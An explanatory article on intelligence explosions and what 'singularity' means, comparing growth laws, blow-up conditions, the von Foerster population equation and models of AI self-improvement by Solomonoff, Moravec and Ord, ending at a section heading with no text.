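# Intelligence explosion and the definition of a singularity: what could become infinite in finite time

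## What it means to say that intelligence becomes infinite

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. On the usual account, it would happen once AI systems became better than people at building AI systems. Many writers call this event "the singularity". In the narrower mathematical sense, a growing quantity has a singularity at some date if it exceeds every finite value before that date. Almost everyone who has written on the subject expects an intelligence explosion but denies that anything will become infinite.

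### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument at least three times. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. The version most often quoted is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

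Good did not explain why such a machine could improve on itself, and not just on human work. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposes that people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than any of them. M1 is then also the better designer, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one people can design. Since people designed M1, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, M2. The same reasoning applied to M2 gives M3, and so on for as long as each machine does what it is capable of.

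Chalmers distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). He argues that, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention intervenes, AI will lead to AI+ and AI+ to AI++, with each step taking at most decades. This would be an enormous but finite increase in intelligence.

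Even if each machine can design a better one, it does not follow that intelligence will grow past every limit. Suppose that M1 scores 1.5, M2 scores 1.75, M3 scores 1.875, and every later machine closes half of the remaining gap to 2. The machines improve forever but never reach 2. Chalmers therefore needs the step from AI+ to AI++ as a separate premise, which he calls the key claim of the intelligence explosion.

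In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) used "explosive" to describe speed relative to the past. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then one with that of "the baby Newton". They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and more economical design. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which he defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Good also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling at which its work would still look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans, which is a weaker claim than limitless growth.

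In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore also says that Good cared about how the explosion begins and never argued that improvement would continue without limit. Loosemore counts a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level as an explosion, even if it takes a century.

To get an infinity, Chalmers has to add an assumption that Good's passage lacks, namely that each generation also thinks twice as fast as the one before. The time needed to design the next generation then keeps halving, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. Ray Solomonoff had already published a similar argument about computing speed in 1985. Chalmers says that this process would truly deserve the name "singularity", but that it could not run indefinitely under the known laws of physics.

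### Three uses of "singularity"

Besides the mathematical use just described, "singularity" has another use that goes back to a conversation the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. In it, John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress and of a singularity in history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made this idea famous. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Prediction fails at that point because people cannot foresee what minds superior to their own will do. No quantity has to become infinite for this to happen, and the pace of change, which Vinge calls "an exponential runaway", would stay finite at every date.

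In its loosest sense, "singularity" means any very fast change. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, describes it as a future time when extremely fast progress radically changes the world, and says that writers have used the term inconsistently. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature, from accelerating change to the moment when growth begins to slow down. One is "infinite progress", which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. The possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory of an infinite state of information at the end of a collapsing universe.

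Sandberg complains that some critics assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. That objection would be fair against someone who predicted an infinity, but it does not apply to Good, Vinge or Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky describes a feedback loop that produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones "before it hits physical limits".

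Even specialists now mostly use the word "singularity" loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, notes in a footnote that only hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, leads to an actual singularity. It adds that the word is now commonly used for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, including one whose mathematics contains no singularity.

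### Definitions that name the quantity

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote that report, had earlier proposed stricter definitions. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level, whereas an intelligence singularity is infinite intelligence in finite time. Similarly, a speed explosion is a rapid increase in computational resources, and a speed singularity is an infinite increase.

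The general definition refers only to "an observable quantity", so anyone who announces a singularity has to specify which quantity they mean. Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence. In a society of software minds whose computers get faster and faster, the inhabitants may notice nothing if everything in their world speeds up uniformly. People watching from outside will soon be unable to follow events and may see only noise. Computing speed has exploded by definition in this example, but it is unclear who, if anyone, has observed an explosion of intelligence. Hutter expects physics to prevent a singularity in the strict sense, but thinks that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would come reasonably close to one.

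In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the economist Ihor Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition because it avoids disagreement about what level would count as exceeding human intelligence, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level.

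This is right about thresholds, but it leaves open which scale they are on, and Kendiukhov's own illustration shows why that matters. The model measures machine intelligence by processor performance, sets today's machines at a hundredth of the human level, and lets performance double every 18 months. Machines reach the human level after about ten years and then take over the engineering, and the strong singularity follows about two years later. Processor performance becomes infinite at that point. Whether intelligence does too depends on how it relates to performance, and the model equates the two.

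Good's 1965 passage fits the weak definition much better than the strong one, although Kendiukhov also writes that it "anticipated" the latter. Good describes machines that surpass people, but doesn't mention any quantity becoming infinite or a date when that would happen.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the most careful explanation of why someone would build a model with an infinity in it while believing, as Kendiukhov does, that nothing can reach infinity in practice. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is not sure that anyone working in the field expects the infinity to happen. They expect the model to stop matching reality at some earlier point, but until then it may fit better than an exponential over a very wide range of capabilities. Used this way, the date at which the model reaches infinity marks a time before which some force missing from the equation must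 take over.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that machine intelligence will "go to infinity" may mean that it will get very large, that it will grow ever faster, that it has no upper limit, or that it will be infinite by a certain date. These are different claims, and simple arithmetic can distinguish them. Each quantity in the table starts at 1.

| Claim | Example | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
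|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets very large | Doubles every year, then stops at 1,000 | 32 | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Grows ever faster | Doubles every year | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Has no upper limit | Gains 1 every year | 6 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Is infinite by a date | Equals 10/(10 − t) after t years | 2 | 10 | no finite value | no finite value |

The quantity that stops at 1,000 would satisfy Loosemore's definition of an explosion if 1 stands for the human level. For nine years it is indistinguishable from the quantity that doubles forever, so a record of accelerating growth does not show that growth has no ceiling. The quantity that gains 1 a year has no ceiling but never speeds up, and it takes about a million years to pass a million.

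A year before it becomes infinite, the quantity in the last row is only 10, the same as the one that gains 1 a year and far below the one that doubles. It overtakes the doubling quantity less than four days before the end. An infinity at a finite date therefore describes the very last stretch of a curve, and it may give little indication of how large the quantity is at any earlier time.

A quantity that becomes infinite by some date must also get very large, have no upper limit and, at some stage, grow faster than any fixed rate. But a quantity can do all of these without ever becoming infinite. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and is squared every year grows to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and, in the fifth year, about 4.3 billion. It eventually outgrows every exponential, yet it is finite on every date. Ord thinks that researchers have neglected this kind of growth because the equation they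 usually choose makes anything that grows faster than exponentially reach infinity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction and uses "singularity" only for a capability that becomes infinite in finite time.

### Measures, inputs and self-improvement

All four claims are about a number, but intelligence has no built-in numerical scale. A measure of intelligence is a rule that assigns a number to a system according to how well it performs, such as the percentage of questions it answers correctly. An input is a resource that produces ability, such as computing power, data, research labour or better algorithms. Most inputs have natural units, so it is easy to substitute them for intelligence, as Kendiukhov's model does with processor performance. Loosemore concedes that no existing measure of general intelligence is both precise and usable far beyond the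 human range, but argues that a common-sense notion is enough. That may be true for the claim that machines will be as far above people as people are above mice, but "infinite" is harder to make sense of without a scale.

Growth in an input also doesn't translate into growth in capability at a known rate. Genewein and colleagues allow that exponential growth in effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and the efficiency of algorithms, could produce linear or exponential growth in capability, or anything in between. Ord makes a related point about recent economic models, in which the quantity that grows is how efficiently AI systems use their computing power. Ord says that these models describe an efficiency explosion, and that an intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled.

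Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and a singularity as the hypothetical end state. The mechanism can operate without leading to either of the others. Ord uses the term recursive self-improvement even when people still do almost all of the work, or when the gains soon fizzle out. Yudkowsky's older definition also requires each improvement to increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

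Researchers have proposed several quantities that might become infinite. Computing speed is the oldest. Recent economic models use the efficiency of AI research and of the systems that carry it out. The others are a score of ability, the reward an agent can expect to collect per second, and knowledge, which information theorists measure in bits and economists infer from labour productivity.

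## When a growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date

Whether any of these quantities could become infinite by some date depends on how its speed of growth changes as it gets larger. Most models of self-improving AI express this with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k is a positive constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p describes the feedback. If A doubles, the yearly gain stays the same when p = 0, doubles when p = 1 and quadruples when p = 2.

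### Three kinds of growth

If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, A initially grows at 0.1 a year whatever the value of p, and all later differences in growth come from the feedback.

When p is below 1, A grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p = 0, A is 1 + 0.1t after t years, a straight line. With p = 1/2, A is (1 + 0.05t)², which speeds up but eventually falls behind every exponential.

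When p is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate is constant. A is e^(0.1t), and it doubles every 6.9 years for ever.

When p is 2, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A. This case is easiest to solve using 1/A, which starts at 1 and falls by exactly 0.1 a year. After ten years 1/A reaches zero, and A becomes infinite. The formula is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), the same curve as 10/(10 − t) in the previous section.

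| Growth exponent | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 | 3 |
| p = 1/2 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| p = 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | no value |

With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5, and the third 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. After year 10 the formula gives negative numbers (−10 in year 11), which don't describe anything.

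For every p above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. If A starts at 1, this takes a time of 1/(k(p − 1)). With k = 0.1, that is 5 years for p = 3, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. A small error in p near 1 can therefore move the date by centuries or remove it.

### The blow-up condition

Real feedback may not follow a power of A. The more general equation dA/dt = f(A) allows any function f that gives the speed of growth at each level of A. Ord derives the condition under which A reaches infinity at a finite date by adding up the time A takes to grow through all the levels.

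At level A the quantity gains f(A) per year, so a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The blow-up condition is that the integral is finite, in which case A passes every finite level before t*. For A to keep growing, f must also be positive at every level from A₀ onwards. If f falls smoothly to zero at some level, A never gets past it.

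For f(A) = 0.1A², the climb from 1 to 2 takes 5 years, from 2 to 10 takes 4 years, and from 10 to 100 takes 0.9 years. All levels above 100 together take 0.1 years, so A goes from 1 to infinity in 10 years. For f(A) = 0.1A, each doubling takes 6.9 years. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many doublings, so exponential growth never reaches it in finite time.

### Growth that outruns every exponential but stays finite

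No power of A produces growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. Ord gives a simple equation that does:

dA/dt = kA log A

The percentage growth rate is now k log A. This exceeds any fixed rate once A is large enough, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. The percentage growth rate of A is also the speed at which log A rises, so log A rises at k times its own value. This means log A grows exponentially and is finite at every date. A is therefore finite at every date too, although it grows as an exponential of an exponential.

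Suppose that A starts at 2 and k is again 0.1. (If A started at 1, it would not grow, because log 1 is zero.) A is 6.6 after 10 years, 168 after 20, 1.1 million after 30 and about 27 million billion after 40. It squares itself every 6.9 years. With k = 0.69 it would square itself every year, like the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256 in the previous section.

A small change in a growth law can determine whether a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. If the growth rate is proportional to A log A, multiplying it by log log A still does not produce an infinity, but squaring the logarithm does. With dA/dt = 0.1A(log A)², a quantity that starts at 2 becomes infinite after 14.4 years. The following growth laws come from a longer table that Ord published in August 2026. They omit constants, and t* is the date when the quantity becomes infinite.

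| Speed of growth, f(A) | A grows roughly like | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−A) | log t | No |
| 1/A | √t | No |
| constant | t | No |
| √A | t² | No |
| A^0.999 | t^1000 | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A log A log log A | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | Yes |
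| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

In the last row, dA/dt = 0.1e^A. If A starts at 0, it becomes infinite after ten years, but it is only 2.3 after nine years and still below 20 one second before the end. When the feedback is stronger, more of the growth happens in the final moments.

Ord argues that growth like A log A looks like an unrealistically narrow target only to someone who has assumed a power of A from the start. Under that assumption, even exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge" case, and A log A looks narrower still. But if A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, the result is A log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because it avoids an infinity. Ord concedes that growth could easily be pushed away from this form if ideas become harder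 to find or researchers duplicate each other's work. The result also changes if improvement comes in rounds that each take some time, because a continuous equation leaves that time out.

### Why a limited record cannot settle the question

The blow-up condition covers every level of A up to infinity, but people can only measure growth over a limited range. Suppose engineers track A from 1 to 100 and find that it grows at exactly 0.1A² per year. Their data would be the same whether this rule continues to hold above 100 or the percentage growth rate stops rising there. In the first case, A becomes infinite about five weeks after it passes 100. In the second, A grows exponentially from then on, so it is about 272 in year 10 and finite on every later date.

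The opposite mistake is also possible. If a quantity A grows at a speed of 0.1√A per year, it takes 180 years to get from 1 to 100, and its percentage growth rate falls throughout. If the speed then switches to 0.0001A² per year, which has the same value at A = 100, A becomes infinite 100 years later.

Researchers often summarise such data by an elasticity, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%. If dA/dt follows a power of A, the elasticity is that power, p, and a value above 1 means that A reaches infinity at a finite date. If dA/dt follows A log A, the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 at every level where A grows, but A never reaches infinity at a finite date. Between a thousand and a million this elasticity averages 1.1, so someone who fitted a power to that range would find p = 1.1 and could wrongly calculate a date at which A becomes infinite.

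Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an infinity, and recommends checking whether the elasticity itself is rising or falling. A rising growth rate is even weaker evidence. If a score grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, the score would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date.

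### An infinite slope at a finite level

A quantity's growth rate can become infinite while the quantity itself stays finite, so a singularity in the sense people sometimes use, the moment when progress becomes infinitely fast, does not require any quantity to become infinite. For example, A = 2 − √(1 − 0.1t), with t in years, starts at 1 and reaches 1.68 after nine years, 1.9 after 9.9 and exactly 2 after ten. A gains only 1 over those ten years, but its slope starts at 0.05 a year and grows without limit as t approaches 10, so the curve ends in a vertical line.

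Hutter's definition requires an infinite change in the quantity, so A has no singularity here. The speed of progress does have one if speed is treated as the quantity. A quantity can reach an infinite level by a finite date only if its slope grows without bound, but an infinite slope doesn't guarantee an infinite level.

### The equation that made world population infinite in 2026

The best-known historical fit of this kind is to the world's population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that crowding, which is usually assumed to slow the growth of animal populations, might not slow human population growth because people communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against hunger, disease and other hazards, so its percentage growth rate could rise with its size.

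To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve by least squares. In round figures, the result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people in year t. In the growth equation this corresponds to p = 2.01, which is almost the worked example with p = 2. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%, over nearly two thousand years.

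The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The stated uncertainty was plus or minus 5.5 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

Population figures can be used to check how well the formula did afterwards. In *News just in* (2026), the mathematician Sarah Hart gives the years in which the population reached 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion. Gibbs puts it at roughly 3 billion in 1960. For July 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives 8.3 billion.

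| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 480 | 8.2 to 8.3 |

For more than thirty years after publication, the population was, if anything, larger than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's website, which collects the follow-ups, lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, and the explainer *End of the world in 2026?* places the visible departure around 2000. These accounts are compatible, because the formula's values were below the real population at first and had to reach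 it before they could exceed it.

Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, just as the paper appeared. The formula required the rate to keep rising, from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000, until the population's doubling time was about six months by the end of 2025. Instead, the population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to grow from 4 to 8 billion, which Hart describes as slowing down to "merely exponential growth". Statistics Times gives a growth rate of 0.83% for 2026. The population thus stayed close to the curve for about three decades after the mechanism behind the curve had stopped working.

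The population was about 8.3 billion when the date passed, or slightly less by the U.S. Census Bureau's count. Growth had slowed because people were having fewer children. Women had five on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and Hart reports that the birth rate fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year. The bureau expects the population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

A good fit over two millennia did not determine the date. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent in the denominator is 1.17, which corresponds to p = 1.85. Fitting a hyperbola to growing data will produce a date whether or not the data contain good evidence for one. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a playful essay, fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and finds that only one of the measures curves towards infinity.

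Von Foerster and his co-authors also did not believe that there would ever be infinitely many people. Their claim applied only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not expect it to. The paper ends by discussing how people could hold their numbers steady, which at the time would have meant halving the birth rate. Von Foerster was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) reads the infinity as an argument that if people are clever enough to escape famine and disease, only deliberate self-regulation will stop their growth in time. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and says that von Foerster expected some limit to stop growth first.

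### What an infinity in a model means

Like von Foerster, people who model intelligence explosions usually expect their equations to fail before reaching infinity. Ord compares these models with exponential growth, which often describes the start of an S-shaped curve very well because whatever eventually stops the growth has almost no effect at first. The population formula also fails when extended far enough into the past. Von Foerster and colleagues noted with some amusement that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

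A ceiling can have little effect on the earlier part of the curve. Suppose that A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1000), with t in years, so it can never exceed 1,000. It reaches 10 only eight days later than it would without the ceiling (dA/dt = 0.1A²), and 100 seventeen days later. At year 10, when the version without a ceiling becomes infinite, A is about 185, and it passes 990 about five weeks after that. The version without a ceiling is wrong about the end, but its timing is accurate to within three weeks over a hundredfold increase. An exponential with the same starting value and initial growth rate would have reached only 2.7 by year 10.

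World population departed from its curve much sooner, about thirty years before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. It was then less than twice its 1960 level and had not run out of food or room. The date of an infinity is therefore only the latest time by which growth must depart from the curve, and the equation gives no information about what will stop the growth or how early.

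## Computing speed and the time each round of improvement takes

Computing speed is easy to measure because engineers can count the operations a machine performs per second. The argument that it could become infinite in finite time is that faster computers would speed up the research that makes computers faster. This works only if the time needed for each improvement shrinks quickly enough.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

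In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) turned this argument into two equations. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years while people do all the research. If AI systems equal to the whole community of human computer scientists then join the research, the community is twice as large and a doubling takes two years.

Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and t is in years:

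dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = 0.173c

In the first equation, R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. With R = 1, a year's budget at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. In the second, the percentage growth in computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. The constant 0.173 gives a doubling every four years when c is 1. Together, the equations imply

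dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so this is growth with p = 2. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff gives the time until then as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 delays that date by only about 17 years.

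The middle case was his forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would reduce that to 100 million, and spending ten million a year from then on gives R = 0.1. The research community then doubles in about 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and reaches a hundred times its original size six weeks before the equation makes it infinite.

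Solomonoff predicted only the hundredfold increase, remarking that "infinity is a bit high". He took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down, most likely because computing would stop getting cheaper at the assumed rate. Prices had kept falling only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, such as transistors and then integrated circuits.

A simpler version of the argument, which Hutter quotes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, leaves out the money. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the computers. Each doubling then halves the time needed for the next, as in Chalmers's version of the argument:

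2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast and 1.4 days remain. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and the next doubling has to take one minute. In that minute the researchers must design a better chip, manufacture it and move onto the new hardware.

### How fast the machines must speed up

The total time can be finite even if speed does not double in every round. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the minimum growth in speed that would be enough. In his model, computers add to the world's knowledge, W, at a rate proportional to their speed, V, and V depends on W.

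Moravec first assumed that each unit of knowledge multiplies computing speed by the same factor, which makes speed infinite in finite time. This would be reasonable if innovations were independent. For example, a sorting algorithm that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the speed together make sorting four times as fast. But Moravec thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker relations. He found that growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but was surprised that speed still becomes infinite in finite time if it is proportional to the square of knowledge.

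The reason is easier to see by adding up the time that each unit of knowledge takes. If the computers are n times as fast when they work on the nth unit as they were on the first, and the first takes two years, the total in years is

2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum grows very slowly but passes every number. The computers produce a million units in 29 years, yet there is no date by which they have produced infinitely many. If they are n² times as fast, the total is

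2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 3.3 years

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed the boundary down further and found the same sequence of logarithms that separates finite from infinite growth in the continuous equation. Ord restates this result for generations of machines that each require the same amount of work. For a singularity to occur, the speed of the nth generation relative to the first must grow slightly faster than n log n log log n, with the product continuing through further logarithms.

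These calculations assume that twice the computing power produces knowledge twice as fast. Hal Finney, quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected in a mailing-list discussion of the 1999 equations that returns would diminish and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff instead thought that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share all their information, while human scientists have to communicate by talking.

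### Ord's theorem on rounds of improvement

Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations describe continuous improvement. In practice, an AI system that helps with research has to finish building a better successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time", borrowing the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

In this model, the nth round takes a time T_n, and the ability A jumps by a finite amount at the end of it. Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

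- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … have a finite sum.
- The gains in A have an infinite sum.

The first condition is necessary because, if the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. The second condition is necessary because, if the gains have a finite sum, A can't exceed a fixed limit, however many rounds finish.

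The two conditions are also sufficient. Let t* be the sum of all the generation times. Since the gains add up without limit, A passes any given level, such as a trillion, after a finite number of rounds. Those rounds finish before t*, because t* also includes the time for all the later rounds. A therefore grows past every finite level as time approaches t*.

Even very large gains in each round don't make A infinite in finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... years, and each multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. But the lengths of the rounds have an infinite sum, so only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and A is still finite then.

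In his other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is almost the same as before, and adds only 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about 101 years, but less than two days before then it is still only about 1,000. Until almost the last moment, A is far smaller than in the first example, where it never becomes infinite.

Vinge expected machines to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". By Ord's theorem, shortening each round is not enough for an infinity in the strict sense, because the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite.

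### A minimum generation time

If every round must take at least some fixed time, nothing becomes infinite in finite time. With a minimum of one day, for example, at most 3,653 rounds fit into ten years, and the sum of 3,653 finite gains is finite, however large each one is.

The time each round of improvement takes can change the outcome even when the rule for improvement stays the same. Suppose that the gain is A² per year and A starts at 1. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If it comes in yearly rounds, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A then grows faster than any exponential but is still finite after any number of years.

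Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and a better way of training a large model takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects improvement to stall soon if the model inside the scaffold stays the same.

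The theorem is mathematical, but the assumption that each generation takes some minimum time is a judgement about engineering. Someone who disputes that judgement would have to describe an improvement loop whose duration shrinks toward zero while it still produces unbounded gains. A loop that takes seconds is not enough, because a minimum of one second rules out an infinity in finite time just as a minimum of one year does.

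### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

Forecasters often track the time A takes to double. In Yudkowsky's series this equals the generation time, because each round produces exactly one doubling. If a round produces more than one doubling, the average doubling time is shorter than the generation time.

The following table compares his series with a process in which every round takes two years and squares A. Speed starts at 1 and A at 2. The doubling times are identical.

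| Doubling time | Shrinking rounds: years elapsed | Speed | Two-year rounds: years elapsed | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 8 | 6 | 256 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 16 | 8 | 65,536 |
| 6.5 weeks | 3.875 | 32 | 10 | 4.3 billion |

In the series with shrinking rounds, speed becomes infinite after four years. In the process with two-year rounds, A is 16 after four years and stays finite at every later date. Each round has twice as many doublings as the one before, but each doubling takes half as long, so the round still takes two years. Doubling times fall toward zero in both processes, so that trend alone is not enough to tell them apart.

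Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He specifically mentions the time taken by pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and by the later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Delays in continuous models

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites Ord's paper and examines a closely related question. In its model, A is the quality of AI software, and better software does more of the research that improves it. With illustrative values from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, p is 1.39 and A becomes infinite after about 16.7 months.

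They first replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea raises A by a fixed percentage and makes the next one arrive sooner on average. A still becomes infinite at a finite date, but that date is now uncertain. If each idea doubles A, the date is 19 months away on average, and the middle 90% of outcomes fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months. This agrees with Ord's theorem, since the waiting times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

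The infinity disappears from the model if each improvement reaches the AI researchers only after a fixed delay, however short. With a delay of three months, for example, the quality of the AI researchers during any three-month period depends only on levels that A reached in the period before. Those levels are finite, so the total progress in the period is finite, and the same holds for the next period. A still squares itself about every 6.4 months once the process is well under way.

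The proof requires the delay to apply to all the feedback from AI labour, so, as Li and colleagues note, it does not cover a system in which some feedback is instantaneous. The disagreement over whether an infinity can occur is therefore partly about whether any improvement can help AI researchers immediately and keep doing so at every level.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a related limit. Its model measures how much a small improvement in research ability contributes to further improvements after one development cycle. If this factor is 1.5, after allowing for progress becoming harder, and a cycle takes six months, the effect of the original improvement can grow by at most about 50% every six months, even if developers spend far more on research. To raise this limit, they would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

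### The phases of an explosion without an infinity

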